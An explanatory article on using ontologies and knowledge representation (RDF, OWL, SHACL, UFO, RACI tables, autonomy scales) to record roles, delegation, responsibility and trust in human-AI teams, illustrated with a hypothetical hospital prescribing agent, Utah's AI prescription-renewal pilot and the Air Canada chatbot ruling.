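# Ontologies and knowledge representation for responsibility and trust in human-AI teams

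## What an ontology is and what human-AI teams ask of it

In computer science, an ontology is a formal, machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations between them and the rules they follow. An ontology for a hospital might contain kinds such as patient, drug and order, a relation such as "prescribes", and a rule that every order concerns exactly one patient. The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed it in the 1980s, and in 1993 the computer scientist Tom Gruber gave a widely used definition of an ontology as a specification of a conceptualization. An ontology combined with recorded facts about particular people, systems and events makes a knowledge base, which a program can search, draw conclusions from and check for contradictions.

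Most ontologies describe subject matter, such as genes, diseases or products. Others describe the people and machines that do a piece of work: who holds which role, how far a machine may act without a person, who trusts whom for what, and who answers for the result. Interest in these descriptions has grown with human-AI teams, which are groups of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently toward a shared goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) find that this broad definition covers very different arrangements. They sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. In one paper they cite, a person and an AI system check faces at the entrance to a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI system take reconnaissance photographs from the air.

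Calling a group a human-AI team leaves open who does what in it. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a team needs well-defined roles that fit each member's expertise (role specification) and a common picture of the task and of each member's part in it (a shared mental model). It also points to a difficulty that all-human teams do not have. An AI system cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, so it becomes unclear how responsibility falls on the rest of the team.

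### A hospital team and its questions

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a doctor, Haas, a pharmacist, Lund, and an AI agent, RxAgent, handle medication orders. For each new order, the agent reads the patient's chart and proposes a dose. Haas approves or changes the proposal, then Lund checks the approved order and dispenses the drug. When a stable patient stays on the same drug at the same dose, the agent may issue the renewal itself. In the terms Hughes and Habli take from the psychology of teams, the work on new orders is sequential, because Lund cannot dispense before Haas has approved, and the roles are functional, because the members' expertise differs too much for them to swap places.

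The team wants answers to these questions:

- Who may approve a given order?
- When may the agent act alone?
- On whom may the doctor rely, and for what?
- If a patient receives a wrong dose, who answers for it?

Ontology engineers call such questions competency questions. They use them first to specify what an ontology must be able to answer, and later to test whether it can.

Utah has had a real arrangement of this kind since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law strictly do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did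 not plan to intervene. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design that gives the system more freedom in stages. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* notes that the pilot excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injectables. A later Utah pilot with another company, August AI, has a limit that matches the ward's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system may authorise refills but may not start a prescription or change a dose.

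The Utah agreement sets out its parties and their powers in prose, and hospitals usually write their policies in prose too. An agent built on a language model typically gets its limits as ordinary-language instructions (a prompt) before the task. A person has to interpret the policy and the model has to interpret the prompt, and usually no program compares the two.

People want these rules in a formal language partly to have a shared vocabulary. The Doctronic agreement, as quoted by the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. A ward, a pharmacy and a software supplier can easily disagree, without noticing, about whether a repeat order at a slightly lower dose still counts as a renewal. People also want rules that a program can check. The threshold of 250 reviewed requests is a count, so software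 can check it before each renewal goes out. The third reason is audit. Nonalgorithmic, citing company data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. With a structured record of who completed and who reviewed each request, anyone with access could get that figure from a query, and could also find out how many of the AI-completed requests a physician had reviewed. All this takes work, and a formal rule fits only the cases its author foresaw, whereas a pharmacist reading a clumsy prose policy can often still tell what it was for.

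### Triples, classes and axioms

The usual starting point for a knowledge base on the web is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has a single form of statement. As W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) explains, every RDF statement is a triple: a subject, a predicate that names a relation, and an object. Some facts about the ward look like this:

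```
order17   proposedBy   rxAgent
order17   hasDose      "5 mg"
rxAgent   is a         AISystem
haas      is a         Doctor
order18   is a         RoutineRenewal
order18   issuedBy     rxAgent
```

A set of triples forms a graph in which subjects and objects are nodes and predicates are arcs. The node `rxAgent` is the object of the first triple and the subject of the third, so a query can follow the link between them. A query for the orders that an AI system proposed returns `order17`, although no single triple contains the answer. In a real knowledge base, each name is a global identifier that looks like a web address, so the ward and the pharmacy can refer to the same drug even if they spell its name differently.

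A triple holds only two things and one relation, which is often not enough. The ward will want to record that Haas approved order 17 at 09:40, after a telephone call, but a single triple has no place for the time or the call. RDF 1.2 lets authors attach such details to a statement. In the primer's example, a man's interest in the Mona Lisa becomes an item of its own with a starting date. An ontology author can also avoid this new feature by treating each approval as a thing with its own triples for approver, order and time.

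Classes say what kinds of things there are. RDF Schema, a small companion language, lets an author declare classes, place one under another, and say what kinds of things a relation connects. OWL, the web standard language for ontologies, goes further. It rests on description logic, a family of logics that give up some expressive power so that a program can compute what follows. A statement about everything in a class is an axiom. Four axioms for the ward, in the notation of description logic:

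| Axiom | Reading |
|---|---|
| RoutineRenewal ⊑ MedicationOrder | Every routine renewal is a medication order. |
| Person ⊓ AISystem ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both a person and an AI system. |
| ⊤ ⊑ ∀approvedBy.Person | Only persons approve things. |
| ReleasedNewOrder ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Doctor | Every new order released for dispensing has the approval of at least one doctor. |

A ⊑ B means that everything in class A is also in class B. The sign ⊓ means "and", ⊤ is the class of everything, ⊥ is the empty class, ∀ means "only" and ∃ means "at least one".

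A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from the axioms and the facts. It derives from the first axiom and the triple about `order18` that `order18` is a medication order, so a search for all medication orders finds it even though nobody entered it as one. Suppose somebody then enters `order17 approvedBy rxAgent`. The third axiom implies that `rxAgent` is a person, but `rxAgent` is already recorded as an AI system, and the second axiom rules out being both. The reasoner therefore reports that the knowledge base is inconsistent. It cannot determine which statement is wrong. A clerk may have picked the wrong name from a menu, or the agent may really have approved the order.

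The third axiom classifies every approver as a person, whereas a programmer might expect it to reject any approver who is not one. Without the second axiom, the reasoner would conclude that RxAgent is a person and report no inconsistency. The third axiom also states what is the case rather than what ought to be, so permissions and duties must be represented by other means. If the agent oversteps its authority, ward staff want a record of the breach, but these axioms produce a contradiction instead.

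OWL cannot express everything the ward means by a routine renewal. The dose on the renewal must equal the dose on the order it renews, and OWL 2, the current version, has no axiom for that comparison. Logics that freely allow comparisons between the ends of two chains of relations are undecidable, meaning that no program can guarantee an answer to every question. Even within OWL's limits, reasoning over a large knowledge base can be slow.

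### Missing records and the open-world assumption

Suppose order 17 has gone to the pharmacy, so the knowledge base now contains `order17 is a ReleasedNewOrder` but no triple about an approval. An OWL reasoner would not conclude from this that the order is unapproved, because it works under the open-world assumption, which treats a fact that nobody has recorded as unknown rather than false. Most people would call the order unapproved, and an ordinary database query for unapproved orders would return it. The open-world assumption suits the web, where no single source holds everything. It also makes sense on a ward, since Haas may have signed a paper form that nobody has typed in yet.

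Under the fourth axiom, every released new order has the approval of at least one doctor. Order 17 is a released new order, so the reasoner concludes that some doctor approved it, but cannot name the doctor. Whoever wrote the axiom probably meant it as a safeguard, but combined with the assumption, it leads the reasoner to infer approval even when none is recorded. Entering Lund, a pharmacist, as the approver doesn't produce a contradiction either. The reasoner concludes that some doctor also approved the order, or that Lund is also a doctor, because nothing in the knowledge base rules that out.

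OWL also allows two names to refer to the same individual. If a rule requires two different people to check an order, a reasoner cannot confirm that `haas` and `lund` satisfy it until somebody states that they are different people.

To flag the missing record the ward needs a second language, one that tests the data as they stand. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) has been a W3C standard since 2017, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of its next version. An author writes a shape, which selects some nodes in the graph and lists conditions on them:

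```
:ApprovalShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass :ReleasedNewOrder ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path :approvedBy ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:class :Doctor ] .
```

The shape requires every released new order to have at least one `approvedBy` triple and every approver to be on record as a doctor. The validator finds that order 17 has no approvals and returns a report marking the data as non-conforming. The report lists order 17 as the node at fault, `approvedBy` as the relation and the minimum count as the failed condition. It grades the failure as a violation unless the shape's author chose a milder grade. If the record had Lund as the approver, the validator would flag that as well, whereas the reasoner only allowed for the possibility that Lund was a doctor. A shape can also compare the dose on a renewal with the dose on the earlier order, which OWL could not do.

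The report covers only the record, so it cannot show what happened on the ward. Haas may have approved the order by telephone, and Lund has to call her to find out. Checking the record is usually enough for a pharmacy, because people can follow the rule "dispense nothing without a recorded approval" and software can enforce it.

Running the two tools together takes some care. By default, a SHACL validator looks for subclass statements only in the data it is checking. If the ward keeps its axioms in a separate file, a shape for all medication orders will skip `order18`, which is described in the data only as a routine renewal, and the validator will report no error. W3C proposes a setting that makes validators also read subclass statements from the shapes file. The opposite mistake is to let a reasoner write its conclusions into the data before validation. RDF allows unnamed nodes, so a reasoner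 could add the unnamed doctor of the fourth axiom as one, which would satisfy the approval shape and hide the missing record. A check for missing approvals should therefore run on only the triples that people and systems entered.

### Responsibility and accountability

Axioms and shapes can't help with the ward's last question until somebody decides what "answers for" means. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty, assigned beforehand, to see to a task or an outcome. Haas, for example, has to see to it that every new order carries a safe dose. Backward-looking responsibility is the attribution of an outcome to an agent after the event. If a patient has received ten times the intended dose, an inquiry might attribute this to Haas, to Lund or to the people who configured RxAgent. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) makes the same distinction, between a duty to bring about a future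 state of affairs and having brought about a past one. Accountability is a relation in which one party can demand an account of another's conduct, judge it and require a remedy. The hospital's medication safety committee can call Haas to account even if it ends up attributing nothing to her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification of the senses of responsibility, uses "accountability" more narrowly, to mean liability to moral sanction.

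Duties and blame are connected, though writers differ on how closely. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) claims only that neglecting a forward-looking responsibility can lead to a backward-looking one. If someone has taken on the duty of ensuring that a decision-making algorithm does not discriminate against women, and an audit later finds that it favours men, it is appropriate to blame that person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that responsibility after the event depends on responsibility beforehand, which also sets its scope. On that view, a hospital that never gave anyone the duty of watching the agent's renewals may find that nobody is responsible for a wrong one, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. One could reply that management had a duty to assign the watching, but then the same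 question arises about management's duty. Either way, the ward has reason to record duties before the agent issues its first renewal.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that AI systems can have tasks but cannot bear moral or legal duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. Lou and colleagues quote earlier research in which AI systems "assume responsibility for tasks", which is compatible with this view if responsibility there means only having the task. In the Utah pilot, Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that holds its AI system to the same standard as a physician, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Insurance can settle who pays for a harmful renewal, but it does not show who had the duty to catch it or to whom that person must explain the failure. A body also cannot demand an account of an arrangement it has not heard of, and the Utah Medical Licensing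 Board wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards.

The ontology therefore needs several relations where everyday speech uses the one word "responsible". If it had only a single relation `responsibleFor`, a query after a wrong dose would return everyone who had a duty concerning the order and anyone to whom the inquiry had attributed the harm, and no query could separate the two groups. With distinct relations for having a task, having a duty, causing an outcome, bearing blame for it and being accountable to someone, the ward can record that RxAgent had the task, Haas had the duty and the inquiry has not yet attributed the outcome to anyone.

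### Foundational ontologies

Even carefully built ontologies can define the same term in incompatible ways. On the ward, an order may be a document, which Haas can amend an hour after writing it. The pharmacy's software may treat an order as the act of ordering, an event that took place at 09:40 and that nobody can amend. If the hospital merges the two ontologies because both have a class called Order, a query for amended orders will return results that neither department can use.

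Foundational ontologies exist to settle such choices once, in general terms. They supply categories that any domain needs, such as object, event, relationship, property and situation, and developers of domain ontologies place their own classes under these. Well-known examples are the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) and the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO). *gUFO* (Almeida, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of UFO in OWL with 51 classes and 47 properties. If the ward puts its orders under gUFO's class of objects and the pharmacy puts its own under events, the disagreement is visible, and a reasoner will report a contradiction when someone enters the same thing as both.

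OWL is less expressive than the logic originally used for UFO, so the translation loses part of the original. Almeida and colleagues partly compensate with SHACL constraints, and they expect users to run SHACL tools alongside reasoners. Domain authors still get patterns for recurring problems. One pattern treats a relationship as a thing with its own properties, which the ward needed in order to represent an approval with a time and a telephone call attached.

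gUFO also sorts classes by how firmly their members belong to them. Person is a kind, and Haas cannot stop being a person while she exists. Child is a phase, which people pass through. The triple `haas is a Doctor` looks exactly like a triple that makes her a person, yet she was a person before she qualified and will be one after she retires, and on her days off the ward will want somebody else to approve its orders. A knowledge base that is to show who may approve an order today has to represent a part that a person takes on for a time and can hand over. UFO has categories for such parts, and for agents and the commitments they make to one another.

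## Describing agents, roles and delegated tasks

### Kinds and roles

In UFO, a role is a class whose members belong to it because of a relation to something else. Members can join and leave a role, unlike a kind such as Person. In Almeida and colleagues' example, a person becomes a student through an enrolment and stops being one when the enrolment ends. A phase such as childhood also ends, but it depends only on the person's own characteristics.

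Suppose the hospital lets Lund, the pharmacist, approve renewals for a month while Haas is on leave. Approver is a role, because Lund can take it on and give it up while remaining the same person. Pharmacist is also a role, because it depends on a licence that the authorities can withdraw.

An author who knows that only people approve orders might make Person a subclass of Approver, which would declare every person an approver. In UFO, a kind cannot be a subclass of a role. gUFO's SHACL constraints flag the mistake, but only if the author has labelled Person as a kind and Approver as a role, because OWL itself does not distinguish kinds from roles.

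In a human-AI team, a person and a software agent can sometimes play the same role. RxAgent works as an order assistant, reading charts and proposing doses, but a junior doctor could do the same work when the system is down. If the ward placed the order assistant role under Person, a reasoner would classify RxAgent as a person and then report a contradiction. UFO has a separate category, the role mixin, for roles that members of several kinds can play. The approver role can stay under Person, which records in the ontology the hospital's decision that no software approves orders.

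### An extra node for each assignment

The triple `haas is a Approver` has no date, so it stays in the knowledge base when Haas has gone home. The ward needs to know who is the approver of this order during this shift, and that fact involves a person, a role, an order and a period, which is more than one triple can hold. Suppose Haas covers order 17 on Monday's day shift and order 23 on Tuesday's night shift, and somebody splits this into pairs:

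```
haas   approverOf       order17
haas   approverOf       order23
haas   approverDuring   mondayDay
haas   approverDuring   tuesdayNight
```

A query for the approver of order 17 on Tuesday night now returns Haas, although another doctor has taken that order over. The pairs have lost the connection between order and shift. As with approvals, the usual remedy is to make the assignment a thing in its own right:

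```
assign31   is a     Assignment
assign31   holder   haas
assign31   role     Approver
assign31   covers   order17
assign31   begins   2026-10-05T07:00
assign31   ends     2026-10-05T15:00
```

A query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF, can then find the approver at a given time:

```
SELECT ?who WHERE {
  ?a :role :Approver ; :covers :order17 ;
     :holder ?who ; :begins ?start ; :ends ?end .
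  FILTER ( ?start <= ?time && ?time < ?end )
}
```

With `?time` set to 09:40 on Monday, the query returns Haas. With 16:00, it returns nobody unless the ward has recorded an assignment for the next shift. A reasoner cannot replace the query because OWL has no way to refer to the current time, so the reasoner cannot infer that an assignment has ended.

In UFO, a node of this sort is a relator, which exists only as long as the parties it connects. The role of student depends on an enrolment, and the role of approver depends on an assignment; both are relators. A relator can have any number of parties, so the ward can add a second doctor to `assign31` without redesigning anything. The drawbacks are that one fact takes six triples and that everyone who writes queries has to know the pattern. gUFO also offers situations, which are nodes for temporary states of affairs, such as Haas being an approver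 from seven to three. They suit an author who wants to keep the class membership and add dates to it.

### Agents, commitments and claims

A relator can also contain what the parties owe each other. *ONTrust* (Amaral, Sales and colleagues, 2026), an ontology of trust built on UFO, summarises the social part of UFO, which divides independent things into agents and objects. Only agents act, and people can ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions only to agents. Haas and Lund are human agents, RxAgent is an artificial agent and the hospital is a social agent. The fridge where Lund keeps the insulin is an object.

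An intention, in this scheme, is an agent's internal commitment to bring about some state of affairs. Its content is a goal, and intentions cause actions. Some actions are communicative acts, such as informing, asking or promising, and these can create obligations between agents. If Haas promises Lund at the start of the shift to decide on every new order within an hour, the promise creates a commitment that belongs to Haas and depends on Lund. It also creates a claim with the same content that belongs to Lund and depends on Haas. With the names slightly simplified, the record looks like this:

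```
shiftAgreement   mediates     haas
shiftAgreement   mediates     lund
commitment4      partOf       shiftAgreement
commitment4      inheresIn    haas
commitment4      dependsOn    lund
commitment4      hasContent   decideWithinHour
claim4           partOf       shiftAgreement
claim4           inheresIn    lund
claim4           dependsOn    haas
claim4           hasContent   decideWithinHour
```

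The claim mirrors the commitment and identifies who is entitled to complain once the hour has passed. It also exposes a gap in written policies, which often give somebody a duty without saying to whom they owe it. A SHACL shape can require a matching claim for every commitment and report commitments that lack one.

Amaral and colleagues hold that a social commitment necessarily involves an intention. This seems too strong for people, who can make a promise they don't intend to keep and still be bound by it. For software, it raises the awkward question of what RxAgent intends. The ward can avoid this question by recording the parties' obligations to each other but not their intentions.

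UFO's treatment of artificial agents supports the same conclusion. Amaral and colleagues treat an artificial agent as a useful abstraction for capturing people's beliefs and intentions, and the commitments it establishes on behalf of a person or organisation. If RxAgent sends the pharmacy a message that a renewal will arrive by eight, the hospital has made the commitment, and the record needs one triple for the agent that sent the message and another for the party committed to the renewal. Ordinary objects cannot make commitments, so when people rely on one, any commitment lies with its producer or with whoever is responsible for it.

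### The Air Canada chatbot

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim for a refund before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why the difference matters. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after booking, and Moffatt booked. Airline employees later said that Air Canada did not allow applications after booking.

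Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this "remarkable" denial (Khan, 2024, *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*). It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

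The ruling places the obligation where UFO does. It gives less support to the idea that software makes commitments for its owner, because the tribunal found Air Canada careless about information on its own website and did not hold it to a promise by the chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that it makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that the decision leaves unclear whether this chatbot used AI. A static page is an object in UFO, so the case fits the rule for objects at least as well as the rule for artificial agents. Under either rule, a knowledge base would assign the duty of care to Air Canada and the claim to Moffatt, and record the chatbot as the channel.

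### Two ontologies for human-AI teams

Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Prompts to Context*, built an ontology specifically for people who work with generative AI. Such work often begins with a short prompt and ends with an output, and leaves no record of who took part, what the task was or which constraints applied. The Contextual Collaboration AI Ontology (CCAI) has classes for these things:

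| Part | Main classes in CCAI | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | HumanCollaborator, GenerativeAIAgent, AgentGroup | Haas, RxAgent, the night team |
| Roles | ManagerRole, ReviewerRole, GeneratorRole, AnalyzerRole; for AI also ToolRole and AIPartnerRole | Haas reviews, RxAgent generates |
| Tasks | Task, grouped into a CollaborationProcess | Proposing a dose, as part of handling an order |
| Resources | ToolResource, DocumentationResource, DatabaseResource, KnowledgeBaseResource | The hospital's drug database |
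| Constraints | EthicalConstraint | No new order without a doctor's approval |

Relations connect the parts. An agent `executes` a task and has an `assignedRole`, a resource is `usedForTask`, and a context, such as a project phase, can have an ethical constraint.

Most such vocabularies describe work after it is done. Lê and colleagues also use theirs to write prompts. A person picks a task from the project's list and writes a request. A SPARQL query then retrieves what the knowledge base holds about the task. A program inserts the results and the request into a template, and the AI system answers the combined prompt. Finally, the program links the output to the task and to the person or system that contributed it.

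The case study followed a mid-sized software company that was building a system to track employees' skills. GitHub Copilot suggested code, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 generated tests and analysed project data. In an earlier incident, an AI system had written part of a profile page for a generic database instead of the project's own, and the mistake took half a day to fix. For the task of letting users view and update their skill profiles, the query returned three resources (a database, a programming interface and a style guide) and three role holders (a developer, the AI code assistant and a tester). These six items appeared in nine rows because the query pairs every resource with every role holder.

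Lê and colleagues then compared prompts built from the ontology with plain prompts. Across 12 tasks, the outputs from ontology-based prompts named all 31 relevant resources and all 32 role assignments, while the outputs from plain prompts named 1 resource and 8 role assignments. All 12 ontology-based outputs had a recorded path back to their task and contributors, and none of the plain-prompt outputs did. Much of this difference follows from the design, since a model can easily repeat a list of resources it receives, and the program creates the recorded paths itself. An output can also name the right database and still misuse it. The study did not measure speed, defects or code quality, which Lê and colleagues plan to cover in a controlled comparison of teams with and without the ontology.

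In the case study, the knowledge base did not immediately reflect a change to a resource, so the prompt contained an outdated reference and a person had to correct the result. On a ward where the drug list changes every week, an outdated ontology is arguably worse than none, because it gives the model wrong information that looks authoritative, whereas without an ontology the model would have to guess.

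The published queries have a weakness that the previous pattern would fix. They find an agent who executes the task and return that agent's assigned roles, but `assignedRole` links an agent to a role without specifying a task. If the developer wrote the code for one feature and reviewed another, the query would return both roles for both features. An assignment node with a holder, a role and a task would keep them separate. The comparison also lists constraints among the four kinds of context a prompt should include, but the published query for the profile task does not retrieve any. Another query does, but it returns a constraint and its label, which a person or a model can read but a program cannot check. Compliance checks are listed as future work.

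The abstract of *Responsible Human-AI Teaming in Military Operations Model* (2026), by Clara Maathuis and Kasper Cools, describes an ontology that represents how people and AI agents behave and interact in military teams, including their autonomy, feedback loops and trust. CCAI also has a class for feedback loops, but Lê and colleagues describe none for trust. Maathuis and Cools's abstract does not name classes or relations, and it reports no test.

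A companion paper shows why the two authors care about change over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a team in which the AI agent's delegated authority is a number that rises and falls:

rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The example is a hypothetical cyber-attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. Later in the run, trust collapses and authority falls with it. The plan passes the legal test of proportionality for only 44% of the mission window. The authors chose the weights themselves, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about real teams. The model does show a limit of the assignment node, which gives Haas or RxAgent the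 same authority for the whole shift. To record authority that shrinks partway through a shift, the ward would have to end one assignment and start another at each change.

### The ward's roles in a RACI table

Many organisations divide work with a RACI table (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). Usually, the responsible party does the work and exactly one accountable party answers for it. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed hear about it afterwards. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose RACI as one way to attribute responsibility when AI agents are involved. Their table has a column for each stakeholder and a row for each scenario, and the letters and the level of risk together determine each stakeholder's responsibility. They contrast this with methods that start from who caused the harm and what that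 party knew.

| Task | Order assistant (RxAgent) | Approver (Haas) | Dispenser (Lund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a dose for a new order | R | A | – |
| Approve or change the order | C | R, A | I |
| Check the order and dispense | – | C | R, A |
| Issue a routine renewal | R | A | I |

In RACI, "Responsible" means only having the task, so RxAgent can be Responsible. Being "Accountable" carries a duty that, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, an AI system cannot bear. A SHACL shape can therefore require that each task has exactly one accountable role and that this role is a subclass of Person.

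The letters belong to roles, and the names in brackets are only today's holders. Since there are only four letters, four ordinary relations are enough to encode the table:

```
issueRenewal   hasResponsible   OrderAssistant
issueRenewal   hasAccountable   Approver
issueRenewal   hasInformed      Dispenser
```

To find who is accountable for a renewal issued at 09:40, a query reads the accountable role from these triples and then looks up its holder in the assignments. When the shift changes, the ward edits the assignments but not the table. The query has to connect the role to its holder because `Approver` is a class in the ontology and an individual in these triples. OWL 2 allows the same name for both, but a reasoner treats the two uses as unrelated.

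The last row of the table should worry the hospital because RxAgent issues renewals without asking, so Haas answers for decisions she may never see. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts a person with no real control over the outcome into the process merely to absorb the liability. A knowledge base with an A in Haas's column will pass every check described so far, but the entry is fair only if Haas can see the renewals, has time to review them and can stop one.

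### What delegation passes on

Routine renewals are a case of delegation, in which one agent hands a goal or task to another. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so involves accountability for the result. Their definition includes a transfer of all three, but the details of their proposal suggest that the delegator gives up little.

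When Haas delegates a renewal, RxAgent gets the work, and Haas no longer has to do it. RxAgent also gets permission to issue the renewal, but Haas keeps her own permission and can withdraw the agent's. The agent's side is now accountable to Haas, and Haas is still accountable to the medication safety committee. Tomašev and colleagues insist that delegators cannot escape accountability by blaming subcontractors.

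*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, makes a related distinction between ownership and delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a permission for a limited time. The owner issues the permission as a signed digital credential that names the agent and expires at a set time. The framework also supports revoking it earlier, for example if the agent misbehaves. A single triple can therefore represent ownership, but a delegation needs its own node, as an assignment does.

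Delegations can also form chains. Suppose RxAgent passes the reading of a patient's kidney tests to LabAgent, which an outside laboratory runs:

```
deleg7   delegator         haas
deleg7   delegatee         rxAgent
deleg7   permits           readChart
deleg7   ends              2026-10-05T15:00
deleg8   delegator         rxAgent
deleg8   delegatee         labAgent
deleg8   subDelegationOf   deleg7
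deleg8   permits           readKidneyTests
deleg8   ends              2026-10-05T10:00
```

Tomašev and colleagues require each agent in a chain to pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, so that an attacker who takes over the last agent does not gain the powers of the first. LabAgent can read only the kidney tests in the chart. A SHACL shape can check that every sub-delegation permits no more than the delegation above it and ends no later.

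A delegated task can lose its original purpose even when every agent has the right permissions. For example, Haas may want the latest kidney result, but LabAgent returns an average over the year. Current AI systems tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that in a long chain each agent will pass requests on without thinking about them. They propose building agents that stop and ask about ambiguous requests. The ward could also record the goal with each delegation, which would at least let someone compare the wording afterwards.

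Each party in the chain checks the work of the one it delegated to. Haas has no agreement with LabAgent and cannot easily inspect it, so RxAgent checks LabAgent's result and passes it to Haas with a signed statement that it has done so. Haas then has to judge RxAgent's own work and whether RxAgent checked LabAgent's properly. To help with the second judgment, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the agent's checking procedures.

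Liability follows the same links. In their account, if A delegates to B and B to C, and C's mistake harms A, then A holds B liable and B seeks recourse from C. The relation `subDelegationOf` can safely be transitive, meaning that a reasoner may follow it through any number of steps, so the ward can trace LabAgent's work back to Haas. If `liableTo` were also transitive, the reasoner would wrongly conclude that C is liable directly to A, although they have no contract.

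The account also assumes that B can pay. RxAgent has no money and cannot appear in court, so the knowledge base has to replace each software agent with the party behind it, which is the laboratory for LabAgent and the hospital for RxAgent. The chain of agents then becomes a claim between two organisations. Ownership in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* links each agent to a human user, so to use it for this step the hospital would have to name a user or extend the scheme to organisations.

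In a long chain, nobody can reasonably expect the person at the start to audit an agent several steps away. Tomašev and colleagues call the result an accountability vacuum. They propose, but do not test, "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. RxAgent's acceptance of liability would be meaningful only if the hospital or an insurer backed it. Any ward could have the agent stop and ask, though this would interrupt Haas. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks where nobody can undo the effects, as when a patient has swallowed a dose.

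## Describing how much an AI system may do on its own

Engineers have long asked when a machine should consult a person, and they usually answer with an autonomy level, a graded label for how much a system decides or does on its own. The delegations in the ward's knowledge base list the actions RxAgent may take. They don't state whether it must ask Haas before it acts or tell her afterwards, which is mostly what the older autonomy scales grade.

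### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
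| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it sees fit |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same freedom to act and differ only in what the person is told. A single level number therefore covers both who decides and who is informed, but a knowledge base could record these as separate relations.

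*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. A system that gathers and analyses data on its own but leaves the choice to a person has a high level for the first two functions and a low level for the third.

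For cars, the usual reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. Its levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car drives itself anywhere.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. The authors treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

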